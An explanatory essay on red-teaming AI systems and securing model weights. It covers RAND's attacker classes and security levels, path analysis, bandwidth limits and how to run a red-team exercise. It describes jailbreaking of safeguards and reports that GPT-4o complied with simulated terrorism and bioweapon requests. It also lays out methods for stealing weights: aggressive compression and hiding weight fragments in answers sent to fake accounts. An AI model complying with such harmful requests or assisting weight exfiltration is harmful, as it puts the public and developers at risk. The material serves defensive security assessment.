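# How well red-teaming measures the security of AI systems and of access to model weights

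## What is being tested, and against whom

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would, to find out how well it would hold up. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian side and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using red teams to assess classified systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, except those with a military or cybersecurity background. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise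 up to that time.

In AI, red-teaming now covers attacks on both the safeguards that keep a model from helping with harmful requests and the defences around the model's weights. The value of a test result depends on which of these the testers attacked and what sort of attacker they were imitating.

### What the weights are, and why anyone would steal them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that encode what the model can do. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against enormous amounts of data. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without going through its developer.

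Much of the vocabulary for protecting that file comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND (2024). They single out the weights largely because a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since exceeded, and put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Apart from computers, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, and may be able to infer that from the file. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, so exfiltration (moving the stolen data out of the defender's systems) is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document.

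Misuse of a model usually involves no theft. People type harmful requests into the same app or programming interface that every customer uses, and the developer can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes such cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the groups it finds abusing AI internal designators and can study how they work because it can see their traffic. If someone steals the weights and runs the model on their own choice of machines, the developer loses these controls. It has no logs of how the model is used and can't recall the copy.

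Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, blurs the line a little because it reproduces some of the original's abilities through the ordinary interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models; DeepSeek had not commented. RAND counts distillation among its routes to a model's weights, although it doesn't copy the weights themselves.

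### The running model and the building that holds it

Developers protect a running model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by adding classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Red-teamers mostly attack these safeguards by rephrasing, disguising or splitting up a harmful request until the model complies. They often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of harmful requests for which the attack works.

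In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests they had run on each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks or design bioweapons with little resistance, while OpenAI found Claude more vulnerable than its own models to certain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). Both companies warned that these were artificial stress tests. Anthropic added that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks with external tools.

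The weights are protected by more familiar defences: networks, passwords, locked rooms, and employees who might be bribed or fooled. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) cites a Financial Times account, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, of stricter control over sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The Decoder also reports biometric access controls and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. A red team testing these defences might write a convincing email to an engineer, exploit an unpatched server or follow an employee through a door. Its goal would be to reach the weights, and perhaps to get a marked dummy file out.

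Few red teams test both AI components and conventional systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. Every AI red team in the review exploited an AI component, and none reported scanning a network or analysing it for vulnerabilities. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. The split is clear, although published papers are an imperfect record of what professional teams do because much of their work is confidential. Sinha and colleagues object to the split because real attackers take the easiest route and have no reason to keep to one kind of target.

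So a good result for the safeguards is poor evidence that the weights are secure, since a thief can steal a model that refuses every harmful request. Even if the weights are well protected, users may still be able to persuade the model to comply with harmful requests. The two problems overlap in places. RAND's list of attack routes includes prompts that cause the surrounding software to run code, which would let an attacker get from the chat window to a server.

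Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attacker's skill. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Even skilled testers would not have found this gap by attacking the classifiers through the public product.

### Security as a claim that could be wrong

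Security becomes measurable when it is defined as the probability that a specified attacker, with specified resources and time, reaches a specified goal. For example, a developer might claim that ten experienced intruders with $1 million and six months have at most a 10 percent chance of copying the complete weights of its newest model. One can at least imagine evidence against that claim.

How secure a system is depends on both the attacker and the asset. In the press release for its study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and gave the most capable state more than an 80 percent chance with the same attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research know-how, examines what it would take to secure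 a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. It notes that one organisation might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 on RAND's scale and its research insights only to level 2. "The company is at level 3" is therefore shorthand, because a security level applies to an asset.

RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many operations are likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent and ten attempts, that is about 40 percent. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts on the same defences are not independent. A flaw that defeats one intruder's plan may defeat the next one's too, and defenders learn. Still, the chance of at least one success over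 a year of repeated attempts can be much higher than the per-attempt probability suggests.

When a company announces only that "we were red-teamed", outsiders don't know which systems the testers attacked, how long they had, whether they started with an employee's password, or whether they got in. Much of this information is in the rules of engagement, the written limits on what the testers may attack, when and how. Sinha and colleagues stress that these rules shape the results because they determine which risks, methods and tools get priority. Majumdar and colleagues report no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming, and they relay a concern that some of it is done for show.

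A company could truthfully say "we were red-teamed" at the second, third or fourth of RAND's security levels, although the recommended testing differs greatly between them. For the second level, RAND recommends mandatory external reviews and a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. For the third, it recommends an elite external team with substantial funding, access to design and code, and a mandate to test insider threats. At the fourth, the company must also make manual and automated attempts to exfiltrate the weights.

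Some work described as red-teaming uses a different method. A penetration test is narrower than red-teaming. Authorised testers look for exploitable flaws in a stated set of systems and usually produce a list of them, whereas red-teamers pursue a goal that a real adversary would have, by any route the rules allow. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an imagined incident, which tests their plans and how well they know them. An auditor compares the controls in place with a written standard, and can confirm that a control exists without trying to defeat it. Paper-based risk analysis uses documents, models and expert estimates to judge how likely an attack is to succeed, without carrying one out. RAND made its feasibility estimates this way.

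### RAND's five attackers and five levels

A claim about security needs a stated attacker, so standard attacker classes are useful. RAND defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to thwart the attacker class with the same number. The resources in the table are upper bounds for a single operation.

| No. | Attacker class (OC) | People, time and budget | What the matching level (SL) should do |
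|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Likely thwart amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Likely thwart most such efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but significant access | Likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
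| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | Likely thwart most such operations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Plausibly thwart most such operations |

The classes describe operations, and a single state can mount several kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. Budgets rise unevenly between classes, growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A defence that can only just withstand OC4 may therefore fall far short of withstanding OC5, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for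 anyone.

The right-hand column depends heavily on the words "likely" and "most", and RAND attaches no numbers to them. The levels come close to the kind of claim described above because they specify the attacker, the time and the money, but they leave the probability vague.

Each level also has a goal, which is to thwart a particular class of attacker, and a benchmark, which is a list of concrete measures that experts thought a system would need at a minimum. RAND offered the benchmarks as guidance, and explicitly not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that aligns its levels with RAND's "security goals and principles" but leaves out the concrete measures. Two companies can therefore both claim SL3 even if one has implemented the listed measures and the other has decided for itself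 that its defences would stop a crime syndicate.

### Where the leading laboratories are reported to stand

The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it independently. If the rating is right, the two companies can probably keep out criminals but should not count on stopping a serious state operation.

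In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes two critics on the record. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. Such steps could slow the companies' work on their models, which partly explains why they have not taken them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to.

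In replies summarised in Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, Anthropic acknowledged that more investment is needed and called protecting advanced models a national security matter on which companies and governments must cooperate. OpenAI called protecting its models a core priority and pointed to several layers of defence. Neither company's reply, as summarised, offered a rating of its own.

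Anthropic's earlier admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little to gain from admitting weakness. Gupta notes that in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. RAND's third level (SL3) is supposed to cover insiders, up to a senior member of the research team, so the admission fits "just below" SL3 better than "at" SL3, unless Anthropic had in mind insiders more capable than RAND's.

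The names of the assessors behind the reported assessments are not public, nor are their criteria or methods. It is unknown whether they measured the companies against RAND's goals or its lists of measures, or whether anyone tested the companies' defenses by attacking them. A rating of "at or just below SL3" could come from a months-long live exercise or from a few hours spent going through a checklist.

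## Paper-based risk analysis, and what an exercise adds to it

In a thorough paper-based risk analysis, analysts list what needs protecting and every way they can think of to attack it. They score how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, choose controls against the feasible attacks, and judge how much risk remains. RAND's 2024 study applied these steps to model weights, and two later standards build on its security levels.

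### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND kept the list of assets short. It chose the weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise. RAND considered five settings where the weights are found: training, research on trained models, deployment inside the company, the public interface, and the premises of another organisation that runs its own copy of the model.

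RAND collected 38 attack vectors, or ways in, in nine categories. Four of the categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the data. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The vectors range from password guessing to military takeover. RAND included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them against real systems. It included others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts testified to attacks that had never become public. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full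 remote control of a device.

RAND based the scores on the judgement of 32 experts it interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The others came from national security agencies, the security industry and independent AI work, and two specialised in insider threats. The experts estimated feasibility on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), commented on drafts of the table, and then discussed the scores at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the published figures are rough central estimates, not calculated averages. RAND disregarded an estimate only when evidence directly contradicted it, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

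A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation, by the most capable actor in the class, could carry out the attack on an average technology company with only basic, widely available protection. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several other attacks have to follow. A high score therefore doesn't mean a high chance of losing the weights. The score also includes the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and the risk, so a low score may only mean that attackers would rather do something else.

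RAND thought that searching for existing flaws in a company's machine-learning software was unlikely to work for an amateur (OC1) and likely to work for the most capable state (OC5). It defines each class of attacker as having all the capacities of the class below. Against the same company, the feasibility of this attack can therefore only rise or stay level from OC1 through the lone professional (OC2), the crime syndicate (OC3) and the routine state operation (OC4) to OC5.

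Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave them out. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their own list of 44 vectors rated human intelligence highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5, at least as a way to obtain research know-how.

RAND assigned each control to the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on the attack that the control defends against. Changing a score from 1 to 2 can therefore move a control up or down a level, but changing it from 4 to 5 has no effect. RAND then adjusted the lists of controls in further rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defence.

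The experts' scores were fairly close for ordinary hacking and for the weaker attackers, but diverged widely for physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence, and for what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible attacks specific to AI were. The lists of controls for SL4 and SL5 therefore rest on the least certain scores.

RAND also gave reasons to think the scores are too low. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on price have a similar bias, because a state that already owns a way to take over a Chrome browser can use it again for much less than the $500,000 it might cost to buy or develop one.

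The final step, judging the remaining risk, is the weakest. The scores describe a company with basic protection, before the controls are added. RAND had only the experts' judgement behind its benchmarks to assess the risk after the controls are in place, and nobody quantified that risk.

### Two standards written from the same scale

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months. They are much more concrete than the goal of "likely" thwarting a syndicate, and an outsider could check them one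 by one. But the researchers chose the 31 attack vectors by judging feasibility on paper.

At the other end of the scale, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies and data-centre operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

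The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved, cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Anyone who has to move more data than the limit allows must carry it out on encrypted physical media.

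Thiergart and colleagues call for testing at several points. Code that will access the weights has to pass tests suited to a state-level threat before anyone signs it. Hardware testing includes physical inspection and checks for counterfeits. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company tests a sample to see whether the chips keep the host computer out of their protected memory, produce valid proof of their identity and configuration, and reject unsigned firmware. The NIST text they build on also lists penetration testing as a way to check software.

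Examining a sample of chips works well for finding a design fault that every chip shares, but much less well for finding sabotage of a few. If an adversary has tampered with 10 chips out of 10,000 and the company examines 100, there is only about a 10 percent chance that the sample includes a tampered one.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge another limit of testing parts separately. In a "composition attack", an intruder combines operations that are each authorised into a sequence that leaks data, and current chips lack mechanisms to prevent this. The draft also leaves other questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A company would have to build an SL5 facility before it could settle such questions by attacking it, and by then it would be years too late to ask the manufacturer for changes to the chips.

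### Detection, delay and response

Path analysis, a paper method used in nuclear security, accounts for time, which lists of controls do not. Analysts model a theft as a route with obstacles and sensors along it, and estimate whether guards can arrive before the thief finishes. The guards stop the theft if they detect it while the remaining obstacles will still delay the thief for longer than the guards take to respond.

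Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process*, a study by Sandia National Laboratories and the US nuclear regulator, give the basic equation:

*P*(effectiveness) = *P*(interruption) × *P*(neutralisation)

Interruption means detecting the adversaries early enough for the response force to disrupt them before they reach their goal. Neutralisation means the response force then gains complete physical control of them.

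To calculate the probability of interruption, an analyst marks the last sensor on the route from which an alarm would still come in time. If there are *k* sensors up to and including that one, with detection probabilities *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, and they work independently, then:

*P*(interruption) = 1 − (1 − *D*₁) × (1 − *D*₂) × … × (1 − *D*ₖ)

The product on the right is the chance that every useful sensor misses. Sensors further along the route don't appear in the formula because they would raise the alarm too late.

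Suppose a thief has to pass a fence, a door and a vault wall, where sensors detect the thief with probabilities of 50, 60 and 90 percent. The thief still has ten minutes of work left after the fence, six after the door and two after the wall, and guards need five minutes to arrive. Detection at the wall would therefore come too late, so the sensor there adds nothing even though it is the best of the three. The probability of interruption depends only on the fence and the door, and is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 percent. If the guards then win nine times out of ten, the system is 72 percent effective.

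Each detection probability is itself the product of several others. Byrum and colleagues distinguish the chance that a sensor detects something, that its signal reaches an assessor, that the assessor judges it correctly, and that the alarm reaches the response force. If each is 95 percent, the overall probability of detection is only about 81 percent.

### A terabyte through a narrow pipe

For model weights, a limit on the outgoing connection can delay a thief as a vault wall does. RAND included hardware-enforced limits on output rate among its measures for SL4. If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the hardware lets out at most 10 megabits per second, copying the whole file takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Suppose also that the company needs 24 hours after an alarm to cut the connection.

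| What the thief sends | Time to send it | Latest alarm that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 9.3 days | 8.3 days into the transfer |
| The file compressed 16 times | 14 hours | 10 hours before the transfer starts |
| The file compressed 100 times | 2.2 hours | 22 hours before the transfer starts |

If the intruder transfers the full file, the defenders have more than eight days to notice. If their monitoring has a 20 percent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, the probability of interruption is about 84 percent. Compressing the file by a factor of 16 reduces that probability to zero, even with the same monitoring, because an alarm in the first second of the transfer would still come too late. The defenders would then have to catch the intruder during the break-in.

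The company could also lower the limit. To restore the 9.3 days, it would have to allow only 625 kilobits per second against 16-fold compression, and 100 kilobits per second against 100-fold. Or it could respond much faster, though a response just under 14 hours would be fast enough only against 16-fold compression.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) claim in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that model weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". They argue that people who compress models usually want to run the compressed version, which limits how far they can go. A thief can compress the file much further and repair the damage later by training the recovered model a little more.

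They split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of typical patterns. They then did the same with the remaining errors, up to four times. After rebuilding the weights from the codebooks, they trained the model further. For Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights, this training used one billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 percent of the amount in its original training data. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

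| Model and uncompressed score | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5 |

A control run confirmed that the knowledge was in the compressed file. When Brown and colleagues gave the same extra training to a model that started from random numbers, it scored 25.6, no better than guessing.

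The claim of 16 times compression is roughly right for the smaller model, though slightly high, since 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11 times compression. It also got only a twentieth as much repair training, so it's hard to tell whether its size or the limited training caused the loss. Either way, a thief wants a stolen model because it is better than the free ones, and a loss that large could remove the reason for stealing it.

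The evidence for 100-fold compression is thinner still. It comes from Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model. Brown and colleagues could reconstruct its weights with little numerical error at 0.1 bits per parameter, which is 160-fold compression. They did not run full evaluations on the compressed model, though the small errors suggest that it would still work, and the error curves suggest that larger models compress better. In the table of transfer times above, 14 hours is a reasonable planning figure, while 2.2 hours is more of a warning about what may be possible.

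### Which assumption carries the result

Brown and colleagues also made a paper model of the theft itself. Their thief has already broken into the server that answers users' requests, and hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers to fake accounts. The number of days needed is:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the amount of data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defenders have a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft on any day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

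For a model the size that GPT-4 was thought to be, they assume 28.8 trillion bits, at most 200,000 fake accounts, at most a tenth of each answer for hidden data, 240,000 bits of text per user per day, and a 0.1 percent daily chance of detection. At the upper ends of those ranges the uncompressed theft takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time. Compressed 32 times, it takes 188 days and succeeds about 83 percent of the time. One changed assumption has turned a hopeless attack into a likely success. (The factor of 32 goes slightly beyond anything for which they report an exam score.)

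Assumptions other than compression also change the result greatly. If each user also receives one image per day, the hiding space grows about fifty-fold, and the theft takes around four months instead of 16 years without compression, or less than four days with it. Raising the daily chance of detection from 0.1 to 5 percent reduces the 188-day theft's chance of success to less than one in 10,000. Brown and colleagues call their detection figure highly situational, and they acknowledge that their model ignores heavier activity and the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, either of which could give the thief away. The model also counts the theft as a failure if it is detected at any time before the last bit leaves, which assumes an instant response. Real responses take time, so short transfers are harder to stop than the formula implies.

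None of the three defences they tried restores the lost time. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together, failed against a thief who first converts each piece to a standard arrangement, although reassembling a whole model this way proved much harder than recovering one layer. A hidden watermark survived further training and is easy to add, but it only helps trace a model after it has been stolen, and they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

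*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument for limiting the total amount of data that leaves a data centre: if only 10 gigabytes get out, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. A limit on speed is weaker because it only delays a patient thief. At 10 megabits per second, about 39 terabytes can leave in a year, so a speed limit needs an alarm to go with it.

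Either kind of limit also restricts paying customers. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who would together receive about 3 terabytes of plain text a day, an average of roughly 280 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would suit a closed research enclave much better than a public chat service. Text generally compresses much more easily than weights do, so a company that compresses its answers can set a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, using a few bits per answer, while the weaker model writes the full text for the user.

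### Why the desk and the exercise need each other

Some attacks can be studied only on paper. No company can let testers extort its engineers or stage a military takeover, although both are on RAND's list of attacks, and no red team has the resources of an OC5 operation. Paper analysis is also easy to repeat. Changing one number was enough to show how compression affects a bandwidth limit, and the defender can do this before buying the hardware.

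An exercise can show whether a control on the list actually works. The paper analysis takes the outgoing limit of 10 megabits per second from the design. A tester who looks for other ways out may find a forgotten backup link that runs at 10 gigabits per second, which could carry the uncompressed terabyte out in about 13 minutes. The 24-hour response is also an assumption, which a tester can check by triggering the alarm at two in the morning on a public holiday and waiting to see who responds.

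Exercises can also expose controls that fail together. Two alarms that each catch 80 percent of intruders will catch 96 percent between them if they fail independently. But if one stolen administrator account can disable both, they may catch nobody. RAND's scores can't reveal this because they rate attacks one at a time, and RAND left creative combinations of attacks out of its assessment. An analyst could include the shared account in a model, but only if they already knew about it.

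Bunn (2019) argues in *Modeling of nuclear security* for combining modelling with exercises. He teaches at Harvard and has long experience with nuclear sites, where force-on-force exercises (mock armed assaults) are an established practice. He thinks the combination assesses a security system better than performance tests and force-on-force exercises alone, because simulation lets analysts explore many more scenarios and designs. He still wants exercises, tabletop discussions and small-group hunts for weaknesses to continue alongside modelling.

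His main warning is that people can model only what they think of. In major thefts from guarded sites, the thieves usually beat security in ways the defenders hadn't planned for. Nuclear safety has had the same problem. No probabilistic risk assessment had included the accident sequences at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, and analysts had dismissed the one at Fukushima as too improbable to worry about.

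A risk model can even make people less likely to notice what it leaves out. Bunn cites a 1978 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People assumed the diagram covered nearly all the possible causes, no matter how much the researchers had left out. Trained mechanics made the same mistake. RAND's table, with 38 rows and five columns of scores, could easily have this effect on a security team, even though RAND says it assumes there are attacks that experts don't yet know about.

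Paper-based analysis also misses how people behave. Guards report patrols they never made, and staff ignore rules they find excessive. Insiders are a bigger problem, in Bunn's account, because they can study the defences for months or years, may switch off the feature the model depends on, and might be among the people doing the assessment. An exercise captures some of this because it involves the real staff at work, but it will struggle to imitate an insider with years to prepare.

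Bunn also lists questions that policymakers should ask about any risk model, starting with which assumptions most affect the outcome and how valid they are. For the theft of weights, those assumptions include the compression factor and the daily chance of detection. He also asks how accurately the model reproduces past events. This is hard to test for AI, because RAND could identify only one or perhaps two cases in which a leading AI model of its time had irreversibly leaked, far too few to check a set of probabilities against.

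US Department of Energy nuclear facilities began using a program called ASSESS in 1989. It goes through all possible paths to a target and ranks them by the probability that guards can interrupt the attack in time. A few years later Sandia added SEES, which takes a single scenario and simulates the fight in detail, down to the shots fired. Analysts needed ASSESS to choose objectively which scenarios to simulate, and SEES to test their assumptions about tactics. Both programs are paper analysis, since nobody attacks anything, but a company can combine path analysis with live testing in the same way. It can use the path analysis to find the outgoing link on which an alarm is least likely to come in time, then have the red team attack that link and record when the alarm went off and how long the response took.

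Those measurements replace the guesses in the model. If the response takes 40 hours instead of 24, defenders still have more than a week after the transfer begins to notice a thief who sends the full terabyte, but they have to catch one who compresses it by a factor of 16 at least 26 hours before the transfer begins. The next thing to measure is whether anyone would notice the break-in by then.

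## How a red-team exercise against model weights is run, and what its result proves

A company can use a red team to test whether anyone would notice an intruder trying to reach its model weights. Banks have hired red teams for similar tests for more than a decade, with regulators observing, and an exercise against model weights can use most of the same method.

### How banks do it

In 2014 the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme in which professional testers attack a bank's live systems while imitating the criminals or states most likely to target it. The EU's central banks followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming). Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such a test, normally at least once every three years.

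Before a TIBER test, the bank lists the functions it most needs to keep running, such as payments. It also sets up a control team, a few employees who know about the test and can stop it. Intelligence specialists work out who would attack the bank and how, then write scenarios for the test. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks, while the bank's defenders (the blue team) don't know about the test. Afterwards the two teams go through the events together, and the bank draws up a repair plan. The test has no pass mark, and the authority confirms only that it followed the rules.

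A patient attacker can spend longer than twelve weeks, so the control team may give the testers a "leg-up" when they get stuck. If the testers can't get into an employee's account, for example, the control team can give them access to one and record that it did so. The testers can then test the defences behind that account.

An exercise against model weights should copy the leg-ups, live systems and secrecy of the bank tests. Live systems matter because a replica of the network would probably lack a forgotten backup link that a real thief might find. The bank tests' independent oversight and threat intelligence are harder to copy. A regulator oversees a bank's test, whereas an AI developer usually hires its own testers, sets their limits and decides what to do with the report. The banks' intelligence specialists can also study a long history of robberies, while RAND found only one or two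 cases in which a leading model had leaked.

### Choosing the attacker and the target

The organisers first decide which attacker the testers will imitate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions for them to settle in advance, including what would count as success and whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. RAND's attacker classes are a convenient starting point because they already include a headcount, a period and a budget.

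Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) shows how much the wording of the attacker profile affects what a red team can test. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, introduced with Claude Opus 4, are meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, among others. They are not meant to stop states that single out Anthropic, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A red team testing ASL-3 could therefore act as a gang that steals an engineer's password, but not as an engineer who already has that access.

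Next, the organisers create a decoy file of worthless numbers for the testers to steal, so that the real weights stay in the building. The decoy should be as large as the real file and sit behind the same controls. A decoy of a few megabytes would get past a limit on outgoing data that might have delayed a terabyte for days.

The decoy also should not have alarms that the real file lacks. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes non-binding plans from October 2024 to set out fake model weights as traps for intruders. Such traps are a sensible defence but poor targets for an exercise, because if an extra alarm goes off, the defenders will look more alert than they are.

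It also helps to score separately whether the team opened the decoy, copied it within the network and got it out, because different defences should prevent each step. A team that copies the file but can't send it out has found a serious weakness, even though its attempt officially failed.

### Starting position, rules and secrecy

The testers can start outside with no access, or inside with a foothold such as an employee's account (an "assumed breach"). Starting outside is more realistic, but the team may spend all of its 12 weeks getting in and never test the defences around the weights. An assumed breach tests those defences but doesn't show how hard it is to gain the foothold. A report should therefore state what access the team started with alongside the result, for example "given an ordinary employee's account, the team copied the decoy in nine days".

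The rules of engagement protect customers, staff and other companies from the test, but they also rule out routes that a thief could use. For example, some partners host copies of Anthropic's models. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security, including their own penetration tests, but if a partner doesn't agree to take part in the exercise, the testers must leave its copy of the weights alone. The result then applies only to the copies on Anthropic's own systems.

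Very few people should know about the exercise, because defenders who expect an attack will watch their screens more closely than usual. But if nobody knows, somebody may call the police or shut down a data centre. The people who know, called the control team, need at least one member with the authority to halt the test, and should not include anyone whose behaviour the exercise is meant to examine. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each request for access to the weights. If nobody has warned these approvers, an exercise can show whether they read the requests or just click "approve".

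### Keeping records, repairing and retesting

During the attack, the testers log what they do and when. Afterwards, the organisers compare this log with the defenders' records to check whether anyone noticed each step and how long the response took. Analysts doing a path analysis have to guess these things, so the log is valuable even if the testers never reach the decoy.

If the testers find a security hole that any outsider could use that day, the control team should have it closed at once rather than wait for the final report, even if this spoils the scenario.

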